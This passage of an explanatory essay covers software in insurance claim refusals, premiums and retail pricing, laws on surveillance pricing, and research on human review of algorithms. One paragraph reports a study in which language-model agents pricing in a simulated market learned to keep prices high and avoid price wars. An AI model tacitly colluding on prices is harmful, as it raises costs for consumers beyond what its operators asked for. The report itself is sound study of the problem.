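Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with the strongest cases have the most reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all refusals. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or die first, and others pay a small bill to avoid the trouble. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

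A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have sent in missing records afterwards. An appeal can also fail even though the refusal was wrong, as Van Terheyden's first appeal did.

In 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, cited figures showing that about 80% of certain Cigna prior authorisation refusals were overturned. According to ProPublica, she wrote that if the company's commercial plans were similar, its PxDx system was making people pay for care that their policies covered. The comparison may not hold, because PxDx handles small claims after treatment, and people may appeal against those for different reasons and with different success.

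Reviewing a sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, avoids this problem. In a 2022 study, the federal health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Applied to all of 2019, that rate would mean 84,812 wrongful refusals. The sample covered all kinds of requests and didn't isolate those that involved software. Reviewers could check a random sample of PxDx or nH Predict cases in the same way.

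Further reports by the inspector general on refusals of care after hospital stays led two senators to demand more records from the three insurers, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

### What a clinician has to do

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review medical necessity. This wording covers even a list as simple as PxDx. The tool must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. It also can't refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

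In California, only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can refuse care as medically unnecessary. They must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would be very hard to reconcile with that requirement. The requirement is more specific than the test in European data protection law, which is whether a person was meaningfully involved.

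The law sets no minimum time and doesn't stop an insurer from rewarding doctors for speed. It also leaves out many Californians, because federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage and employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules.

Medicare sets its own rules for Medicare Advantage and tightened them from 2024. An insurer must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the specific patient's circumstances. Medicare officials told Ross and Herman that software may help forecast the length of a stay, but that an insurer can't end payment because of the forecast alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. For Frances Walter, that would have meant checking whether she could dress herself on day 17.

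A regulator can check whether a doctor signed the decision to end payment, but it is harder to tell whether she would have ended it that day without the software's forecast. The Senate staff recommended auditing insurers whose refusal rates jump, and strengthening rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. An audit could also check how often doctors extend payment past the forecast date, and what happens to coordinators who ask for an extension.

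### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. The trial covers a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

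Medicare has hired technology companies to review requests for these treatments. Their software can sort the requests and support quick approvals, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's rules. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip prior authorisation, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Letting software approve but not refuse makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient in pain, whereas a mistaken approval wastes public money and sometimes exposes the patient to pointless surgery. Similar reasoning supports Kentucky's automatic release of low-risk defendants. But the companies receive a share of the spending that their reviews avoid, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinicians who guard against the software's mistakes therefore work for companies that earn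 more when those clinicians refuse treatment. Publishing each company's refusal rates and independently checking a sample of refusals would help to show whether this incentive affects the clinicians' decisions.

### Premiums set by formula

Insurers also use formulas to set premiums, usually without anyone considering the individual customer, and few people object to that. For policies that Americans buy for themselves, the Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary the price only by age, area, tobacco use and the number of people covered:

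premium = base rate × age factor × area factor × tobacco factor

If an invented insurer charges a 21-year-old $300 a month, the standard federal age factors give these prices for non-smokers in the same area:

| Age | Factor | Monthly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.000 | $300.00 |
| 40 | 1.278 | $383.40 |
| 64 | 3.000 | $900.00 |

The formula is executive because it sets the price without anyone deciding whether this particular 64-year-old should pay $900. A human reviewer would have nothing to add, since her age and address determine the price. Staff with discretion could make the system less fair by charging favourites less. The buyer also sees the price before she buys and can compare it with others, whereas a patient learns that a claim has been refused only after she has paid for her cover.

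People who object to premiums tend to object to the pricing rule itself, because a person applying the same table by hand would charge the same prices. Before 2014, many American insurers charged sick people more or turned them away. Congress banned health as a factor rather than requiring a doctor to approve each price. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ended the exemption that let insurers base premiums on sex.

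An insurer can reasonably let software refuse a claim when the policy has lapsed. Medical necessity is different because it depends on facts the software may not have, such as whether a patient can climb the stairs at home. Similarly, if a life insurer priced cover using an opaque prediction about each applicant's health, its customers could fairly ask for a person to look at what the prediction had missed.

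The families suing UnitedHealth claim that members overpaid for their insurance, because part of the premium was for decisions by medical staff, which they didn't get. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The families replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had raised it too late.

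## Shopping: prices set without a person deciding each one

Grocery shoppers, like people buying health insurance, see the price before they pay and can go elsewhere. This protects them less online, where a shop can show two customers different prices for the same box of cereal, and neither can see the other's price.

In shops that use pricing software, a manager usually chooses the software's goal and limits, and the software then sets thousands of prices that nobody looks at one by one. The shopper still decides whether to buy, but she rarely knows what the price depends on.

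### Why two shoppers may see different prices

Dynamic prices change over time, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. A taxi app, for example, charges more when it rains and many people want a car. In a randomised price test, software shows shoppers different prices at random so the seller can learn how many will buy at each. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about the customer, such as her location, past purchases or estimated income.

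If one shopper pays $2.99 and her neighbour pays $3.69, the reason could be dynamic, random or personalised pricing. They can rule out dynamic pricing by comparing screens at the same moment. To tell random pricing from personalised pricing, they would need to compare many people's prices and know something about each person.

Retail analyst Neil Saunders, interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction*, thought personalised pricing was not yet widespread among mainstream retailers, but said software has made it easy for those that want it. He thought people accept changing prices for flights and taxis because seats and cars are scarce, but are much less likely to accept them in shops, where goods are plentiful.

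Some of the best-known examples of surveillance pricing are weak. According to the New York City Council, quoted in Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, a behavioural economist revealed that a ride company raises fares when a customer's phone battery is low. The economist appears to be Keith Chen, then at Uber, who told NPR in 2016 that people with low batteries were more willing to accept a high fare, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. The council also cites a television whose price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the shopper pulled into the store's car park. That is better evidence of a price based on location, though it concerns one retailer. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that many of the companies accused of surveillance pricing deny it.

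### How software picks a price

To choose a price, software must first estimate demand, meaning how many people will buy at each price. In an invented example, a supermarket pays $2.00 for a box of cereal and tests three prices, each on 1,000 shoppers picked at random.

| Price | Profit per box | Boxes sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 210 | $210.00 |
| $3.40 | $1.40 | 168 | $235.20 |
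| $4.20 | $2.20 | 92 | $202.40 |

The software sets the price at $3.40. Real systems usually fit a curve to such results so they can estimate sales at prices they haven't tried, and they may account for the season or competitors' prices.

The estimates can be wrong. If 18 fewer people had bought the cereal at $3.40, that price would have earned $210, the same as $3.00, and a difference of 18 could be due to chance. This is one reason to run large tests.

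The software also optimizes only for the goal it is given. The $3.40 price earns the most on cereal this week, but some shoppers may resent it and do their whole weekly shop elsewhere next month. A manager who wants to avoid losing those shoppers has to include that in the goal or limit the price.

### What the Instacart study found

Instacart is an American app for ordering groceries from supermarkets for delivery or collection. It bought Eversight, a pricing software company, in 2022 and began offering price tests to retailers in 2023, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the changes were negligible for any individual shopper.

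In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union checked the prices shoppers were seeing. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four tests volunteers joined a video call, and in the fifth they sat together in a conference room. In each test, they all put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, but didn't buy anything.

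Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in screenshots complete and correct enough to use. The researchers found:

- 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five.
- Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest gap was 23%, for example on corn flakes at $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69.
- Totals for the same basket differed by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, some people saw $114.34 and others $123.93.

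Shoppers fell into groups who saw identical prices throughout. At one Target, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven such groups.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7% price difference could cost a household about $1,200 a year, using Instacart's estimate that a family of four spends $17,424 on groceries. But the 7% seems to be roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would pay $1,200 more only if it were always in the most expensive group instead of always in the cheapest.

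The study also can't show whether the tests raised prices on average. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. If that was $4.89, the other 38% got a discount, but if the standard price was lower, most shoppers were shown a higher one.

At another Safeway, everyone saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Nobody paid more because of this, but some shoppers saw a discount twice as large as others did, which could persuade them to buy.

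### Who set the prices, and on what data

Instacart said that it used no personal or demographic data in the tests and assigned customers to groups at random. The study likewise found no evidence of personalised prices. Price differences had no statistically significant link to age, income, race or sex, or to how often people used the app, where the researchers asked about it. With 193 volunteers across five stores, the study could have missed a small effect.

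Instacart said that food brands advertising on its app may use data on customers' behaviour to decide who gets a discount, so a shopper could see a random shelf price and a personalised coupon on the same screen.

Responsibility for the tests was less clear. Instacart said that retailers set their own prices and that only ten of them ran tests. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Instacart had therefore chosen the prices that shoppers saw under Target's name.

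Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. It announced that two families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts on different customers. If only one family gets a $1 coupon, the two still pay different amounts.

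### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A supermarket that overcharges normally loses customers to its rivals, which limits how far its software can raise prices. But the rivals may use pricing software too. Landlords who used RealPage allegedly shared data through one system. Economists have also asked whether separate programs could keep prices high without sharing data or exchanging messages.

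Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They built a simulated market in which two programs each chose one of 15 prices, round after round. Each program kept a table of how much profit it expected in the long run from every price, given what both had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the best estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had chosen. In one typical setting the rule was:

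new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

Nothing in the rule mentions cooperation. The last term does make the program care about the future, including how its rival will respond.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than firms would if they were competing. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is what firms make when they compete and 100% is what they would make as a single monopoly. Pairs of programs typically ended up between 70% and 90%. The gains were smaller with more firms, but they didn't disappear.

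To check whether the programs had just failed to learn that undercutting was profitable, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. The same pattern of reward and punishment keeps prices high in a human cartel.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,300 that day. The other then starts a price war, and for four days each earns only €600. Over the five days, the station that undercut makes:

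€1,300 + 4 × €600 = €3,700.

It would have made €5,000 by leaving its price alone. After enough repetitions, a program will stop undercutting its rival, although nobody has told it to and the two have no agreement.

### Whether this happens outside the laboratory

Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues' programs faced stable demand and the same few rivals, and usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that, for such reasons, the algorithm these programs used gave no immediate cause for alarm. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rival programs that had learned something different.

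The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for ones that suddenly began changing prices more often and reacting to rivals faster.

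Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't rise if only one seemed to have adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both had, according to the 2020 version of the paper. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that is just over 2 cents. The increase appeared only about a year after both had switched, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

Stations may have adopted the software when they were already changing their strategy, which would make its effect look larger. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each brand's national adoption rate. They still had to infer which stations used the software, and they couldn't examine how it worked. The results are good evidence that competition weakened when both stations automated their pricing, but they don't prove that the programs punished each other as the simulated ones did.

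Language models may remove the objection that pricing algorithms need too much training to learn to collude, because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of them set prices in a simulated market. The models, mainly GPT-4, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The instructions didn't mention collusion, but small changes in their wording affected prices. Models told to put long-run profit first charged more than models reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Avoiding a price war was a stated aim in some of the models' written plans.

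GPT-4 is now an old model, and this market was simulated too. Still, a shop owner who writes an innocent-looking instruction about long-run profit could end up with high prices she never asked for. Antitrust law would be hard to apply, because it mainly forbids agreements between competitors and there may be no agreement here.

### The case for personalised prices

Personalised prices can make some customers better off. In the cereal example, suppose the shoppers include regulars, who buy the brand at almost any price, and bargain-hunters, who buy it only when the price is low.

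| Price | Boxes sold to regulars | Boxes sold to bargain-hunters |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 80 | 130 |
| $3.40 | 78 | 90 |
| $4.20 | 72 | 20 |

If the software can tell regulars from bargain-hunters, it will charge regulars $4.20 for the cereal and bargain-hunters $3.00. The supermarket's profit rises from $235.20 to $288.40. All 130 bargain-hunters who buy are better off than they were at $3.40, including 40 who wouldn't have bought at that price. The 78 regulars who would have bought at $3.40 are worse off.

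So 62.5% of the people affected gain, but customers as a whole lose. The 72 regulars who still buy pay an extra $57.60 in total, while the bargain-hunters gain at most $52 (130 × $0.40).

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found the same combination in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), a field experiment with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. In 2015 the site charged small firms $99 a month to advertise jobs. Dubé and Misra randomly showed each new customer one of ten prices between $19 and $399. They then trained a model to predict how much each firm would pay, based on what it had told the site about itself, and tested the resulting prices on a second group of customers.

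ZipRecruiter could increase its profit by an estimated 55% by replacing its $99 price with a much higher single price for everyone. Personalising the price would raise profit by another 19%, for a total gain of 86% over the old price. More than 60% of customers, the firms estimated to be most sensitive to price, would pay less with personalised prices than with the best single price. The rest would pay more, and total consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, would fall.

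The 60% figure depends on which price is used for comparison, and far fewer firms would have gained relative to the $99 they were originally paying. Critics also use the results selectively. In the Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the sponsors of a New York State bill attribute an 84% rise in ZipRecruiter's profits to its use of customer data, although most of the gain Dubé and Misra found came from raising the price for everyone.

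Small firms buying job adverts are also different from families buying food. A pricing model charges more to people who are likely to pay, and they aren't always rich. Someone with no car and only one shop within walking distance may have little choice. Personalised supermarket prices might help or hurt poorer shoppers overall, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

### Laws that require a notice

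Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use personalised pricing to display a clear notice with the price. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to National Law Review. The same law restricts charging people different prices based on characteristics such as race or disability, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Requirements*.

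The notice gives shoppers little useful information. As Groundwork Collaborative points out, it doesn't say which data the company used or whether the price went up or down. The bargain-hunter charged $3.00 and the regular customer charged $4.20 would see the same notice. Companies may also hide the notice. In January 2026 the state's attorney general complained that shoppers could reach Instacart's disclosure only by clicking on fine print.

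From July 2027, Connecticut will require some online businesses to display a more useful notice, "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Only shoppers whose price was raised would see it, so a regular customer charged more than a bargain-hunter would at least know to look elsewhere.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, also favoured disclosure in a draft statement in August 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that consumers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, according to the trade publication Forkast. On that view, the problem is that customers are misled, and a clear enough notice could fix it, though a notice wouldn't help someone with nowhere else to shop.

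### Laws that cover certain shops or data

Other laws prohibit some personalised prices but limit the ban to particular sellers.

| Law | Who it covers | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and food delivery services | No raising the price of tax-exempt food for one consumer because of her personal data | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | No customised prices based on personal data, with exceptions | 1 July 2027 |
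| Seattle | Large grocery retailers | No individual prices based on personal data | After the mayor signs |

New Jersey has also restricted prices based on a consumer's data. Forkast reports that the state's Fair Price Protection Act allows penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and lets courts triple the damages. Maryland's law is much milder, because only the state can enforce it and a business that corrects a violation within 45 days is not punished.

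Shops may be able to get around Maryland's law. Legislators dropped a phrase that would have covered higher prices for a "group of consumers", so a shop that charged all its regulars more might argue that it hadn't singled anyone out. The law also bans only price increases and allows various promotions. The invented supermarket could list the cereal at $4.20 for everyone and send bargain-hunters a coupon for $1.20. They would pay $3.00 and the regulars $4.20, as before. Whether that is legal would depend on how strictly a court reads the exception for promotions.

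Seattle's ordinance banning AI "surveillance pricing" applies only to groceries, though FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'* describes it as comprehensive. The council passed it 7 to 2 and sent it to Mayor Katie Wilson, who had welcomed it.

### New York City's ban

New York City's bill covers almost every kind of business that sells to consumers in the city. The council passed it on 12 November 2026 by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, but intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting his signature on 4 December. The bill becomes law when he signs it or after 30 days without a veto, and takes effect a year later, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). A similar state bill passed the legislature in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late November.

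Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, the city's bill bans charging customers different prices for the same thing if an algorithm used personal data to set all or part of the price. It exempts insurance and prices based on creditworthiness. Taxi apps can still use a customer's location to calculate trip length or demand for cars.

Discounts remain legal if a business discloses the conditions and offers the discount to everyone who meets them. Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) explains that a shop may give a discount to people who say they are veterans, but not to people it has guessed are veterans from other data. It may reward people for past purchases, but may not combine its purchase records with their browsing history. The supermarket could therefore offer a coupon to anybody who hadn't bought the cereal for three months, but couldn't restrict it to people its model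 had classified as bargain-hunters.

Business groups say the bill will cost shoppers money. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, objects that the bill's definition covers everyday personalised discounts. The Partnership for New York City warns in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that firms facing both city and state rules would probably drop all discounts based on data. The ZipRecruiter results give the groups some support, since most customers there did better with personalised prices than with the best single price, but the losers lost more than the winners gained. The bill also leaves shops many other ways to offer a lower price.

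A shopper will also gain the right to ask what personal data a business considered in setting her price, and how. The right also covers lawful discounts, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). It makes personalised prices easier to contest, although she has to suspect something before she asks. Only the city can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each customer or transaction.

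Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that a federal court has blocked New York State's ban on rent-setting algorithms and treated pricing recommendations as commercial speech. They think the city bill's limits on processing data and advertising personalised offers could be open to the same challenge.

The ban might not have stopped Instacart's tests, because if the software really assigned shoppers at random, it didn't use personal data to choose their prices. The city could argue that keeping a customer in the same price group requires data linked to her account, but a company could answer that a random number contains no information about her. Dynamic prices also fall outside the ban. A companion bill that New York City Council (2026) announced in May would limit some of them by forbidding grocery shops to raise a price within a 24-hour period.

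In October the city's consumer protection department proposed a rule that would cover all these kinds of pricing. Under the rule, a company that breaks consumer law could not escape liability by showing that its technology caused the violation. A shop could still let software set every price without human review, but it would be as responsible for an unlawful price as if a manager had set it.

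## How much human review changes the outcome

When software sets prices in a shop, usually nobody reviews each one. In most of the other cases, someone has the right to overrule the algorithm, and the organisation using it often cites that right in its defence. The table compares what that right means in practice in each case. The rent row describes RealPage's software as the government alleged it worked before the settlement.

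| Case | Formal role | By default | Who can override | Cost of overriding | Best available measure | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail scores | Advisory | Nothing happens until the judge decides | Judge | Usually none | Influence of about 6 points in two randomised trials | Bail conditions, yes; time in jail, no |
| VioGén | Advisory | The computed level stands | Officer, upwards only | A higher level means more police work | 95% agreement; influence unknown | The level, yes; an attack, no |
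| Rents | Advisory, or executive with auto-accept | With auto-accept, the new rent takes effect | Property manager | A written reason and perhaps a call to her boss | 40–50% of recommendations accepted; influence disputed | Partly, through compensation |
| News feeds | Mediating | The ranked feed appears | Reader | A tap, sometimes repeated | Some political views shifted by 5–7 points | The feed, yes; the accounts followed because of it remain |
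| Credit scores | Advisory to the lender | Refusal below the lender's threshold | Lender's staff, if the lender lets them | Often a manager's approval | Low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases"; influence unknown | She can reapply, but may have lost the purchase |
| Health claims | Advisory | Refusal once a doctor signs | Insurer's doctor | Time to open the file | Cigna expected 17,800 extra refusals a year for one test | The bill, yes; missed care, often not |
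| Shop prices | Executive | The price appears | Manager, by changing the limits | Low, but she rarely sees single prices | 100% agreement by design; influence unknown | A refund, if the shopper notices |

An algorithm's formal role is a poor guide to who effectively decides. Bail scores, VioGén ratings and Cigna's list are all officially advisory. The Dane County judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, but Spanish officers kept 95% of VioGén's ratings and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. Unlike the judge, who had to reach a decision whatever the score was, Cigna's doctors only had to sign the refusals.

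The table's measures differ, so they can't be used to rank the seven systems by effective authority. Only the bail and news feed figures come from experiments that compared similar people with and without the algorithm. The Cigna figure is the company's own forecast, and the figures for VioGén and rents are agreement rates.

Official descriptions of algorithms often leave out what makes them hard for staff to override. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines an entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to the register, the caseworker has the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions caseworkers decide under. They may be short of time, and if they depart from the recommendation, they may have to write a justification for quality assurance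 staff to check.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may act on a wrong suggestion, as when a detective arrests a man because face recognition software picked him out, despite evidence that he is innocent. They may also fail to act, as when an officer overlooks an obvious danger because the software gave no warning.

Automation bias is hard to tell from ordinary error, since someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have reached it alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first gives the right answer, then abandons it after seeing a wrong one from the machine. According to the paper, findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, so giving reviewers more time may help less than expected.

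The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a little extra work has this effect, requiring a written reason and a call to the manager's boss could plausibly have a larger one. Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

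People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice they should have taken, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

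In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both mistakes on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, similar in age and education, who had taken the same test in nine countries. The cadets judged better when to trust the advice, which may reflect their training in making decisions with AI. But people who choose a military academy may have differed from the public before that training, and the 12-minute survey did not test decisions made in combat.

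People may also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

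The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to bias. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore mixed, although Kentucky judges' overrides showed a similar racial pattern. If it does happen, the override rate could still look normal, because reviewers might correct the algorithm's mistakes about one group but leave the same mistakes about another uncorrected.

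Interviews give a more favourable picture of how professionals use advice. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services staff in Britain and the United States about tools that flag children at risk. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, though some did more than one of these. The one who deferred said she would investigate a child with five risk flags even if her own meetings with the child had raised no concerns. Snow thought this might be caution rather than faith in the tool.

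Five of the 13 weren't yet using the tool, so they described what they expected to do. People may also defer to a tool more than they realise or admit. Combining a tool with human judgement doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since seven of the nine who did so also showed signs of bias. Several said they would treat a low-risk boy more cautiously because a similar child's case had gone wrong the week before.

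### When people and algorithms do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To allow comparison across tasks, the paper expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

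On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An organisation concerned only with accuracy would therefore usually have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One team had tested the same design on different tasks:

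| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely recognise fake reviews, for example, has little basis for deciding when to overrule software that is better at spotting them.

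This creates a problem for human review, because organisations often adopt an algorithm hoping it will be more accurate than their staff. It also partly explains why discretion helped suppliers who had information about their customers that the credit model lacked. Having the AI explain its answers or state how confident it was made no significant difference, although regulators often recommend explanations.

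In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The AI systems are also old, and the participants ranged from doctors to people doing paid online tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on oversight is either theory or based on artificial checking tasks, so little is known about how people oversee AI at work.

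Many decisions also have no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, instead tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This measures the score's influence without requiring agreement on who deserved a place.

### When checking every case adds errors

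Even careful reviewers can make an accurate system worse. Suppose an algorithm decides a million benefit claims and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 errors. Reviewers then check every claim. They correct 30% of the errors but wrongly reverse 1% of the 980,000 correct results:

20,000 − 6,000 + 9,800 = 23,800 errors.

The reviewers rarely reverse correct results, but they see 49 correct results for every error. To reduce the total number of errors, they must therefore correct errors at more than 49 times the rate at which they reverse correct results.

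| Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 20,000 |
| 30% | 1% | 23,800 |
| 40% | 1% | 21,800 |
| 50% | 1% | 19,800 |
| 30% | 0.5% | 18,900 |

With wrong reversals at 1%, the reviewers would have to correct more than 49% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. If they still corrected only 30%, they would have to cut wrong reversals to below about 0.61%. The second change looks much smaller, but reviewers who hesitate to reverse a result will probably correct fewer errors too.

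The same reviewers would reduce the number of errors if the algorithm were less accurate. If it got 10% of claims wrong, they would correct 30,000 errors and introduce 9,000 new ones, leaving 79,000 instead of 100,000.

In the original example, the reviewers agree with the algorithm in 98.4% of cases. Only 38% of their overrides are right, so more overrides of the same quality would add more errors. A regulator might still demand them if it took the high agreement rate for rubber-stamping.

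The total also counts all errors as equally bad. If every error the reviewers correct is a wrongful refusal and every error they add is a wrongful payment, review prevents 6,000 wrongful refusals but adds 9,800 wrongful payments. That is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Spain's rule that officers may raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it reflects a similar judgement about which error is worse.

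Reviewers can do more good if they see fewer cases. Suppose the software sends them only the 50,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 12,000 of its errors. At the same rates, the reviewers correct 3,600 errors and add 380, leaving 16,780 errors with a twentieth of the work. These claims are probably harder to judge, but if reviewers still corrected 3,600 errors, review would help unless they wrongly reversed about 9.5% or more of the correct results they saw.

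The other 8,000 errors would then never reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review with and without AI flagging as the only filter in SNAP, the American food aid programme. If reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, checking flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors the AI missed, raised that number to 24.

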